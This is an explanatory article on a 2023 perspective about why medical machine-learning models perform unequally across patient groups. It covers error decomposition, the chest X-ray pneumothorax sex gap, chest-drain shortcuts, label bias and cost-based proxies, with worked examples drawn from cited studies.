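# "The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning" (Petersen, Holm, Ganz and Feragen, 2023)

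## What is the article about, and how does it divide up a model's errors?

A medical prediction model takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray or clinical notes, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some other outcome. To build one with machine learning, developers collect past cases with recorded outcomes (the training data), and a program adjusts the model's settings until its predictions fit those cases. The model often works better for some groups of patients than for others. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) ask why this happens and what it would take to fix it.

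"The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning" appeared in July 2023 in *Patterns*, a Cell Press journal. It is a perspective, in which the authors argue a position from existing studies and statistical theory without running a new experiment. Eike Petersen was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Technical University of Denmark, working on fair and robust machine learning for medicine. Aasa Feragen works in the same university's computing department. Melanie Ganz works in computer science at the University of Copenhagen and in a neurobiology unit at Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital. Sune Holm works in the University of Copenhagen's Department of Food and Resource Economics.

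Ganz, Holm and Feragen had already sketched the problem in a short workshop paper, *Assessing Bias in Medical AI* (2021). They discussed one case about chest X-rays and one about depression, where men may under-report their symptoms and so leave false negatives in the training data. They asked whether an inequality with a biological origin is unfair in the same way as one with a social origin, and they worried about methods that reach equality by making predictions worse for some people. The X-ray case became the opening puzzle of the 2023 article.

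### The X-ray puzzle

The case comes from *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020), which tested how diagnosis changes when one sex is scarce in the training data. The researchers used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and labelled for 14 chest diseases. They built training sets in which women supplied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the images. Every split had 48,568 images, and the male and female sets had equal numbers of cases of each disease, so neither the amount of data nor the frequency of disease could explain a difference. They trained a neural network called DenseNet-121, repeated the experiment over 20 random splits, and tested each model on men and women separately. Two other network designs and a second dataset,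 CheXpert, with 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients, showed the same general tendency.

They measured performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Models performed worse on each sex when they were trained only on the other. Even when the smaller group made up 25 percent of the training set, models performed significantly worse on it, averaged across diseases, than when the set was balanced. Raising a group's share above half brought no significant benefit, so models trained on a balanced set performed about as well on women as models trained only on women. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that dataset builders should put diversity first.

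Two diseases don't fit this explanation well: pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and pleural thickening, which affects the membrane around the lungs. For both, Petersen and colleagues note that a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men. The gap was even wider when the training set was half women and half men, presumably because the added images of men helped the men but did little for the women. No disease clearly showed the reverse. Ganz and colleagues had put the pneumothorax result more starkly, writing that the best model for women was also the worst model for men, yet still diagnosed men better than women.

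Women cannot be underrepresented in a training set that contains only women, so something other than their share of the data must explain the gap. The article mentions results from heart and brain MRI that are similarly hard to explain, and suggests that breast tissue may obscure the lungs in women's X-rays. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023), by a team that includes Petersen and Feragen, has since cast doubt on the breast tissue explanation. It found that the pneumothorax gap persists in the NIH images whatever the share of women in training, but reverses in CheXpert. The NIH gap therefore still needs an explanation other than the share of women.

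### Three sources of error

Petersen and colleagues describe two reasons a model may perform worse in one group of patients than in another. The model may fall short of the best performance that the available inputs allow in that group, or that best performance may itself be lower than in other groups. Telling these apart requires a definition of "best". They use a standard one from statistics, the Bayes-optimal prediction, which is the best prediction possible from the given inputs with unlimited training data and an ideal model. For example, if 30 out of every 100 patients with exactly the same inputs have a disease, the Bayes-optimal prediction for each of them is a 0.3 probability of disease. Improving on that prediction would require measuring something else about the patients.

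Petersen et al. measure error mainly by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 for no disease and 1 for disease. A lower score is better. A prediction of 0.3 has a squared error of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the patient turns out to be ill and 0.09 if the patient is healthy.

The central equation of the article splits this error, separately for each group. The authors adapted it from Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, who had in turn built on an older general result:

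**expected squared error = squared estimator bias + estimator variance + irreducible error**

"Expected" here means averaged over patients in the group and over the many training sets that researchers might have happened to draw. Take a single patient. Let *p* be the Bayes-optimal prediction, *f* the prediction of one particular trained model, *m* the average of *f* over all the possible training sets, and *y* the true outcome. Then the average of (*f* − *y*)² equals

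(*m* − *p*)² + the average of (*f* − *m*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and averaging each part over the patients in a group gives the equation above. The cross terms vanish because *f* scatters evenly around *m*, *y* scatters evenly around *p*, and a new patient's outcome has nothing to do with which training set the researchers drew.

Estimator bias, *m* − *p*, is the gap between the model's average prediction and the Bayes-optimal one. "Bias" is a technical term here and doesn't imply prejudice. A model that is too simple to capture the pattern in some group will err in the same direction whichever patients it was trained on. Estimator variance is how much predictions change from one training set to another, and it tends to be high when a flexible model was trained on few patients of a given kind. Statisticians also speak of epistemic uncertainty here, meaning uncertainty that more data can reduce.

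Irreducible error is the error that remains even with the Bayes-optimal prediction, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, suppose that a share *p* of patients with the same inputs are ill, so the optimal prediction is *p*. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² for each ill patient and *p*² for each healthy one, and the weighted average simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the inputs make the diagnosis certain. The article calls the level of irreducible error in a group task difficulty. Petersen (2023), in a blog post with the same title as the article, stresses that this means difficulty "in a purely statistical sense". A task can be hard in this sense even if a radiologist finds the images easy to read.

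A group's share of the training data can affect estimator bias and estimator variance, but not irreducible error. This is why the equation is consistent with the pneumothorax result.

Petersen and colleagues consider faulty labels, which matter a good deal in medicine and which Chen and colleagues had set outside the scope of their work. The 2023 article separates the true labels (patients' actual conditions) from the observed labels (the conditions recorded in the dataset). Any error in the recorded labels is label noise; systematic error, such as the underdiagnosis of one group, is label bias. Petersen and colleagues define task difficulty against the true labels, so bad record-keeping can damage a model without making the task any harder. They also define it for the patients the model will serve, who may differ from those in the dataset, a difference called selection bias.

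### What the decomposition was first for

Chen and colleagues objected to the usual way of fixing unequal errors in research on fair algorithms, which was to constrain the model until the errors matched. This generally made the model less accurate, which they thought hard to justify where a wrong prediction can kill someone. They proved that if irreducible error differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it gets additional information or takes on extra bias or variance. A Bayes-optimal model has no estimator bias or variance, so its error gap between groups equals the gap in irreducible error. Without additional information, only bias or variance can cancel that gap.

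They then tried the method on three prediction tasks. In predicting book ratings, the squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors, and they estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might remove the gap completely. Their model for predicting from census data whether people earned over $50,000 had a Brier score of 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gender gap in the rate of missed high earners by 40 percent. Based on the fitted curves, however, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. By one estimate, the irreducible error rate was 10 to 19 percent for men and 4 to 7 percent for women.

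The third task was to predict from clinical notes which of 25,879 adult intensive care patients would die in hospital. Predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 percent of the sample, even though White patients made up 70.8 percent. Black patients had a death rate close to that of Hispanic patients (10.9 against 10.3 percent) but a very different error rate. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 percent in one ethnic group to 30 percent in another. The researchers used such clusters as a guide to where it would be worth adding patients or measurements.

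Estimator variance is easy enough to measure by retraining the model on resampled data and seeing how much its predictions change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that estimator bias and irreducible error are hard to measure when there are many inputs, as with an X-ray, where every pixel is an input. No estimate of irreducible error comes with a guarantee unless one assumes something about the data. The equation therefore describes precisely what could explain the pneumothorax gap, but nobody can measure all three quantities directly from the images.

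### Two groups, worked through

In a made-up example, each patient's risk given the inputs is either 0.1 or 0.9 in group A, so irreducible error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for everyone. In group B, the same inputs are less informative and each patient's risk is either 0.3 or 0.7, so irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Suppose the model is optimal for group A but has learned little about group B. Its average prediction for everyone in group B is 0.5, which is 0.2 away from the right answer, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance of its predictions across training sets is 0.01.

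| Part of the expected Brier score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared estimator bias | 0 | 0.04 |
| Estimator variance | 0 | 0.01 |
| Irreducible error | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The model predicts poorly for group B. Giving every patient a prediction of 0.5 without looking at the inputs would score 0.25, slightly better than the model does. Better learning can remove 0.05 of the 0.17 gap between the groups, for instance through more training patients from group B or a more suitable model. The other 0.12 will remain, however many patients with the same inputs the developers add.

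A developer who insists on equal Brier scores with these inputs can get them only by making the predictions for group A worse. Moving A's predictions from 0.1 and 0.9 to roughly 0.45 and 0.55 would add the required 0.12 to its Brier score. Patients with a 10 percent risk and patients with a 90 percent risk would then all get predictions close to 50 percent, and nobody in group B would benefit. Closing a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group is called leveling down.

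Suppose that someone finds a new test for group B. It shows that a quarter of the patients at 0.3 have a risk of 0.9 and the rest have a risk of 0.1. Of the patients at 0.7, three quarters have a risk of 0.9 and the rest have a risk of 0.1. Every patient in B now has a risk of 0.1 or 0.9, so irreducible error falls to 0.09 and an optimal model does equally well in both groups. The error can fall because it was irreducible only for models using the old inputs. Improving predictions for the worse-served group in this way is called leveling up.

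### The claim and its scope

With the inputs a dataset happens to have, equal performance may be impossible except by leveling down. Better algorithms can recover what a model loses to poor learning, but where the inputs are less informative for one group, Petersen writes in the post that "no amount of 'fair learning' can fix this". The authors nonetheless hold that "there *is* a path toward equal performance in most medical applications", though it may be long and winding. They call near-equal performance an aspirational goal that will often be possible in theory, and say that reaching it may take new data collection or changes to clinical practice.

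In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also published under the article's title, Petersen (2023) makes the claim more cautiously, saying there is no reason in advance why leveling up should be impossible. This is easier to defend than the claim about "most medical applications". The mathematics shows that better inputs would close a gap in task difficulty if they exist, but not how often they exist. For that, the authors rely on medical examples, and they don't count the applications in which leveling up has been possible.

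The thesis concerns overall predictive performance, as measured by the Brier score, accuracy (the share of correct yes-or-no predictions) or AUROC. The choice of measure makes little difference to the example above. If half the patients in each group are at each risk level, optimal predictions reach an accuracy of 90 percent in group A and 70 percent in group B, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.70. The three-part equation applies less directly to AUROC, which is calculated from pairs of patients instead of one patient at a time.

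Petersen and colleagues set aside the true positive rate (the share of ill patients whom a model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients whom it flags) as separate measures, because anyone can trade one for the other by moving the alarm threshold. Lowering the probability at which the model raises an alarm flags more ill patients but also more healthy ones. Chen and colleagues had studied missed cases and false alarms separately, and a hospital that has fixed its threshold has to accept the two rates that result.

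## When does a lack of data hurt a group, and when is the prediction itself harder?

Standard training methods adjust a model to reduce its average error over all patients in the training data, a principle called empirical risk minimization. A group that makes up 10 percent of the patients therefore gets roughly 10 percent of the weight. According to Petersen and colleagues, whether this harms the group depends on how much the groups differ and on what the model can learn. They describe three cases.

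In the simplest case, one decision rule is best for everyone. If the same signs on an X-ray indicate a disease equally well in men and women, a model can learn them mostly from men and apply them to women. Having few women in the training data then does not have to increase estimator bias or variance for women.

Predictions for the minority group suffer when the best rules for the two groups differ and the model can't express both. This can happen because the model is too simple or because the inputs don't reveal which group a patient belongs to. Training then produces a compromise close to the majority's rule, which raises estimator bias for the minority. The error counts as bias even when the inputs cause it, because the article defines the best possible prediction as one that can take the patient's group into account.

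In a made-up example, 20 percent of the patients with a certain blood test reading are ill in group A, and 60 percent in group B. The model uses the reading but not the group. If group A supplies 90 percent of a very large training set, the model will predict 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 for everyone with that reading. The squared bias is (0.24 − 0.20)² = 0.0016 in group A and (0.24 − 0.60)² = 0.13 in group B. With equal shares, the prediction rises to 0.40 and the squared bias is 0.04 in both groups, so predictions improve for B and worsen for A. Irreducible error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in B whatever the training set, because it depends only on how often patients with that reading are ill in each group.

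In the remaining case, a flexible model such as a large neural network could learn the best rule for each group, but training may not find those rules. If the groups differ a lot, the model learns little about the minority from the majority's images, and estimator variance is high for the minority. Training may also stop at a rule that suits the majority, which adds bias. Petersen and colleagues think this happened to the X-ray networks that Larrazabal and colleagues trained. A network can easily tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, so it could in effect apply a different rule to each sex, but performance still fell for whichever sex was scarce in the training data.

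### Evidence from heart and brain scans

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, trained networks to outline the chambers and muscle of the heart on MRI scans. The scans came from people without heart disease in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each training set had 176 people and each test set 84. The researchers varied the racial mix while keeping equal numbers of men and women, then varied the sex mix while keeping equal numbers of Black and White people. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and equals 1 when the two are identical.

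| Share of Black or Asian people in training | Black | White (trained with Black people) | Asian | White (trained with Asian people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.974 | 0.913 |

Most of the improvement in performance for Black and Asian people came as their share of the training set rose from zero to 25 percent, which is only 44 people. Performance for White people barely fell when their share dropped from all of the training set to half. A flexible network that needs some examples of each group, but not a majority, would behave this way.

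The sex mix of the training set hardly mattered. Scores for women were 0.955 when it had no women and 0.959 when it had only women, and the researchers found no significant difference between the sexes. The racial differences in overlap didn't clearly lead to differences in the measures doctors use, such as the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

When trained on equal numbers of people from each group, the networks did worse on White people than on Black people (0.952 against 0.964) or Asian people (0.944 against 0.972). Lee and colleagues suggested that White people's hearts may vary more in shape, which would make them inherently harder to outline.

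Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, found a stranger pattern in brain scans. They trained two models to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using training sets of 379 people in which the share of women ranged from 0% to 100%. One model was a logistic regression, a simple formula that combined age with three brain volumes. The other was a neural network that used the whole three-dimensional scan. They tested both models on new people from the same two categories, and on people with mild cognitive impairment, where the task was to predict who would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's within five years.

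The sex mix of the training set made no significant difference to the simple formula, which also outperformed the network. The network did slightly better on both sexes when trained on more women and fewer men. This trend was significant only among people with mild impairment, for accuracy in both sexes and AUROC in men. The effects of age were closer to what one would expect. With more young people in the training set, results tended to improve for younger people and worsen for older people, though most of these trends were not significant.

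The 2023 article offers an explanation. If the best rule is much the same for both sexes but the link between scan and diagnosis is noisier in men, the model learns more about the shared rule from women's scans. Training on them therefore lowers estimator variance for everyone without adding bias. Similarly, if measurements in one group scatter twice as widely around a shared value as those in another, it takes four of them to estimate that value as precisely as one measurement from the other group.

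This idea fits the results of an independent study, *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023). Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues used the same public database and selected 432 people so that the sexes matched in number and age. Their network reached an AUROC of 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men. The sexes scored similarly on two of three clinical scales of severity. On the third, men with Alzheimer's sometimes scored slightly worse, which should have made them easier to diagnose. The brain regions the network relied on varied 10 to 30 percent more among male patients than among female patients.

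That is consistent with men being the noisier group, but neither study tested whether noise causes the benefit of training on women. Klingenberg and colleagues did not vary the sex mix, and they list other possible reasons for the gap, such as more dementia from damaged blood vessels among the men in the study, or more hidden signs of Alzheimer's in the brains of healthy men. The 2022 experiment is also limited because its software aligned every scan to a template built from both sexes, so even the all-male training sets carried some information about women. Petersen and colleagues suggest that this alignment also makes male and female brain scans more alike than male and female chest X-rays, which could explain why the sex mix mattered less than it did for Larrazabal and colleagues.

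### What makes a prediction harder in one group

Petersen and colleagues name two main sources of differences in task difficulty.

Prediction can be harder for one group because its measurements are of lower quality. Abdominal ultrasound images and recordings of muscle activity taken through the skin, for example, tend to be poorer in patients with obesity. A task can also be statistically harder for reasons unrelated to biology. One group may typically get its scans on different equipment, from a different type of doctor or at a different stage of disease.

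The other source is an unmeasured cause that affects the outcome more in one group than in another. Hormone levels fluctuate more in women than in men and affect many diagnostic tasks, so prediction may be harder in women when a model lacks hormone measurements. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, which can complicate predictions about any one of them.

Both sources raise irreducible error because outcomes vary more among patients with the same input data. But the article gives no figures for how much any of these factors worsens a model's predictions, and its main example shows the risk of relying on what is medically plausible.

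### Does breast tissue explain the X-ray gap?

On a frontal chest X-ray, breast tissue leaves the lungs behind it underexposed. Radiologists are familiar with this effect, and the article cites a 1958 paper about removing "confusing breast shadows". Breast tissue was therefore a plausible cause of the gaps that remained when the training data was all female.

In August 2023, a month after the article appeared, Weng and colleagues reported a test of this idea. They trained a separate network for each disease on NIH and CheXpert images, with women making up none, half or all of the training set. Some patients in the NIH data had more than 100 images and could have dominated the results, so they used one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if there was one.

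The pneumothorax gap reverses in CheXpert, which is evidence against breast tissue as the main cause. If it were the main cause, models should perform worse for women in both datasets.

The team then cut off the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance dropped slightly overall, and the gaps between the sexes did not close. This is weaker evidence than the reversal because the cut also removed the lower part of the lungs. If that part mattered more for diagnosing one sex, its loss could have masked a benefit from removing the breasts. A gap can therefore exist without breast tissue in the image, but breast tissue may still contribute to the gap in full images.

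In another experiment, Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on equal numbers of men and women from one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever dataset they had trained on. This suggested that the gaps came from something about the NIH test images or their labels. The team concluded that the gaps were mainly due to unknown features of the datasets, not basic physical differences.

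### Chest drains as a shortcut

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is visible on X-rays. A model can do well in tests by detecting the tube, but this is useless for a patient whose pneumothorax nobody has found yet. Relying on a feature that accompanies a disease in the dataset but isn't a sign of it is called shortcut learning.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, measured how much chest drains help networks detect pneumothorax. They trained networks on 24,000 CheXpert images and got an AUROC of 0.85 when all the pneumothorax patients in the test set had drains, but 0.77 when none did. An earlier study they cite found 0.94 and 0.77 on NIH images.

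*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), which Feragen and Petersen co-wrote, connected the shortcut to the gap between the sexes. Without assuming that drains mattered, the researchers used a program to group images that the network represented in similar ways, then compared the groups with the best and worst Brier scores. Drains were unevenly spread between these groups. The network gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to patients with drains, whether or not they had the condition and whatever their sex. It did worst on pneumothorax patients without a drain and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax.

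Men and women also differed in how often they had drains, and the pattern varied by dataset. In the NIH dataset, 49.5 percent of men and 42.8 percent of women with pneumothorax had a drain. In CheXpert, the shares were almost equal among patients with pneumothorax (50.5 percent of men and 50.2 percent of women), but among patients without it, 23.0 percent of men and 14.7 percent of women had a drain.

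A rough calculation, which is not in the study, shows how these differences could produce opposite gaps. A model that looked only at whether a patient had a drain would have an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of patients with pneumothorax who have a drain and the share of patients without pneumothorax who have one. In CheXpert that gives 0.5 + (0.505 − 0.230)/2 = 0.64 for men and 0.5 + (0.502 − 0.147)/2 = 0.68 for women. The NIH data have no figures for patients without pneumothorax. If drains were equally common among those men and women, the AUROC would be higher for men by (0.495 − 0.428)/2, or about 0.03. The same shortcut would then work better for women in CheXpert and for men in the NIH data, which is the reversal that Weng and colleagues found.

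Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert. With the natural distribution of drains, AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (*p* < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in men and women in the test set, the difference was no longer significant (*p* > 0.1). They concluded that drains cause a large part of the gap.

This is the best explanation so far, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. The researchers had no drain labels for NIH patients without pneumothorax, so they could not repeat the balancing test on the dataset where the puzzle arose. People without medical training supplied many of the labels, and the CheXpert set excluded images that the labelers could not agree on. The best and worst groups of images also differed in other illnesses. The researchers did not examine pleural thickening,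 the other disease for which models performed worse on women even when trained only on women.

Olesen and colleagues looked at atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses, and found a similar shortcut in the cables of heart monitors. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95 percent of the labeled images in the worst-predicted group and 10 percent in the best-predicted group. They think the cables may explain the sex gap for that disease too, but did not run a balancing test.

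### What a remaining gap can show

Shortcuts make it harder to distinguish a model that has learned badly from a task that is hard. Within the dataset, a drain helps predict pneumothorax, so even a Bayes-optimal model would use it. If drains are more informative for one sex, irreducible error in the dataset will differ between the sexes. But the task's difficulty depends on the patients the model is meant to serve. Patients awaiting a first diagnosis usually have no drain, so for them, relying on drains is a failure of the model.

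Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, show how large that failure can be. They trained a network on data in which 75 percent of the pneumothorax patients had drains and most other patients did not. The network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test cases where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and 0.23, far below chance, on cases where it did not. Adjusting the network's outputs separately for patients with and without drains brought both figures to 0.73, with no retraining. The network had therefore learned real signs of disease, but its reliance on drains had masked them. Classifiers built on newer, general-purpose medical image models also relied on drains.

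One can infer from these studies that a gap that persists after rebalancing does not by itself show that the task is biologically harder in one group. Rebalancing changes how many patients from each group the model learns from, but it does not correct for treatment devices, recording errors or differences in equipment. The case for a harder task would be stronger if the gap recurred across hospitals and narrowed when the model received a better measurement of the disease.

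So far, sex gaps on chest X-rays don't recur in that way. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested up to 117 chest X-ray models on each of five datasets. They found no significant sex difference in AUROC in four of the datasets, including NIH and CheXpert. In the fifth, 8 of 54 models showed a significant difference, and seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart and did better on women. If breast tissue put women at a large disadvantage, the gap should have appeared more widely. A small disadvantage could have been missed, because in a comparison within hospitals, a sex gap had to be about 0.035 for the typical model to be distinguishable from chance. Other biological differences between the sexes may also matter for particular diseases.

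The same caution applies to the suggestion that White people's hearts are harder to outline. A follow-up study, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2024), compared scans from 218 Black and 218 White people of matching age and sex. A network could tell the two groups apart with 96 percent accuracy from the full image but only 55 percent, close to chance, from an image cropped tightly around the heart. With the heart blurred out, accuracy was still 91 percent. The network relied mostly on body fat and scanning artifacts. Training the outlining networks on cropped images narrowed the gap between Black and White people, but the gap remained significant. Much of it thus seems to come from outside the heart, though some may come from the heart itself.

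## When does a measured gap give the wrong picture?

Researchers measure performance gaps by comparing a model's predictions with recorded diagnoses, for whichever patients are in the dataset. Petersen and colleagues argue that equal scores on such a test are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for equally good predictions in practice. Worse labels for one group can produce a gap even if the model serves both groups equally well. If the labels miss the same cases as the model, scores can match even though the model misses more disease in one group.

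### Random errors in the labels

Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for 90 percent of patients in both groups. Group A's test labels are all correct, but a random 10 percent of group B's are wrong. In group B, the model's answer matches the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), so its measured accuracy is 82 percent, 8 points lower than in group A, even though the model is equally accurate for both groups.

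The same kind of error can hide a real gap. If group A had the noisy labels, and the model were right for only 82 percent of group B, its measured accuracy would be 82 percent in both groups.

Random label errors do less harm in training than one might expect. If 90 percent of patients with the same inputs are ill, and a random 10 percent of labels are wrong, the records will show 82 percent as ill, and a model trained on them will learn to predict a risk of 82 percent. A true risk of 10 percent becomes 18 percent, while a risk of 50 percent stays the same. Every patient remains on the same side of 50 percent, so the model can still learn the correct decision boundary, as the article points out.

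The probabilities themselves are wrong, however. A hospital that raises an alarm at 15 percent would now flag patients whose real risk is 10 percent. Learning also takes more data, because the two risk levels in this example are now 0.64 apart instead of 0.8 and the labels at each level vary more. Measuring the difference with the same relative precision would take about 2.6 times as many patients, which is a particular problem for a group with few patients in the training data.

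Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that standard chest X-ray datasets have high label noise, which is highest in the oldest patients. Part of any age gap measured on those datasets may therefore come from labeling errors.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose that 100 women have a disease and doctors record 30 of them as healthy. A model that reproduces the records flags the other 70. Measured against the records, it finds every case, but it actually finds only 70 percent of them.

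If the dataset also includes 900 healthy women with correct labels, the model's measured accuracy is 100 percent. A perfect diagnostic test would score only 97 percent, because 30 of its correct diagnoses would count as false alarms. Someone choosing by measured accuracy on this dataset would therefore pick the model, even though the test is better.

A model can copy the doctors' mistakes this closely only if the inputs predict which women the doctors will miss. If doctors instead miss 30 percent of ill women at random, the model will still learn risks for women that are 30 percent too low. A woman whose true risk is 60 percent gets a prediction of 42 percent, which is below the 50 percent threshold. Errors in one direction therefore move the decision boundary, unlike errors that are equally common in both directions.

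The article's examples of label bias include gender bias in mental health diagnoses and racial bias in the assessment of pain. Another is the underdiagnosis of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disorder of the heart's small blood vessels that is thought to affect mainly women.

### When cost stands in for need

Labels can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital, which automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the program. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8).

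The developers had trained the algorithm to predict health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of risk scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Checking the predictions against the algorithm's own labels would therefore have revealed little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to problems in how the health-care system treats Black patients. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

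To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used data on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm would have in advance, so it is a better guide to the size of the problem than to what a new model could achieve. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total costs and 26.7 percent if it predicted chronic conditions.

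Counts of illnesses can miss illness in people who see doctors less often, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. Black patients with the same risk score were sicker on these measures too, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

### The wrong patients, or the wrong comparison

Even with perfect labels, test results can be misleading if the patients in the test differ from those the model will be used on. Datasets often include only people who are enrolled in a health system or who went to a certain hospital. This selection bias affects chest X-ray datasets, where many of the patients with pneumothorax had already been treated with a chest drain.

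Another factor, such as age, can also cause a gap between two groups. Suppose a model is right for 90 percent of patients under 65 and 70 percent of older patients, whatever their sex. If 30 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women are 65 or older, its accuracy will be 84 percent for men and 78 percent for women. The women do get worse predictions on average, but only because more of them are older, so adding more young women to the training data would not help.

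### How label bias spreads between groups

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested what happens when only one group has biased labels. They trained networks on about 192,000 mammograms to distinguish dense from less dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by scanner maker, which a network could identify perfectly from the image. For comparison, they also divided the images randomly into thirds, which a network could not tell apart.

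In one group at a time, they relabeled 30 percent of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as "not dense". They then set the model's threshold so that it would classify 10 percent of the non-dense images in a separate validation set as dense. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels biased in the same way as the training data. The table gives the share of dense images in the affected group that the model detected.

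| Affected group | Share of images | No label bias | Biased training labels, correct validation labels | Biased training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

When a small, recognizable group had the biased labels, most of the harm stayed within that group, and correct validation labels did little to prevent it. For the large Hologic group, the choice of threshold caused most of the harm. With biased validation labels, many correctly identified dense images counted as false alarms. The threshold had to rise to keep false alarms at 10 percent, and the model then missed almost half of the group's dense images. It also found fewer dense images in the other two groups.

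When the affected group was a random third of the images, the biased validation labels reduced the share found to about 0.83 in every third. Because one group's bad labels had harmed all three equally, a comparison between groups would have shown no gap.

Stanley and colleagues note that networks can identify self-reported race almost perfectly from chest X-rays but are less able to identify sex from retinal images. The same labeling error could therefore produce a visible gap in one setting and a general decline in another. They tested only simulated errors in one direction, on groups defined by equipment, and assumed that the original labels were correct.

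### Are younger patients' tumors harder to outline?

Label bias also affects models that outline organs or tumors. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) examines breast cancer MRI, where models tend to outline tumors less accurately in younger women. The team used MAMA-MIA, a public dataset of 1,506 patients with two outlines of each tumor, one from experts and one from a neural network. They trained new networks on 349 patients from each of three age groups and used the Dice score to measure overlap between outlines.

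| Training labels | Test labels | Age 40 or under | Middle group | Age 55 or over | Gap, oldest minus youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automated | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Automated | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |
| Expert, with easy and hard cases balanced | Expert | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |

Testing the same model against automated outlines made the gap look 40 percent larger, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler" effect. Training on automated outlines widened the gap measured against expert outlines by 66 percent. Giving each age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases barely changed the gap, so the team concludes that younger patients' cases are "intrinsically harder to learn".

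The design cannot establish that. The team classified cases as easy or hard largely by how good the automated outlines were, so the categories partly reflect the weaknesses of an earlier network. "Hard" also covered outlines ranging from those that needed small corrections to outright failures, and young patients' hard cases may have been worse than older patients'. The two radiologists who rated the outlines often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

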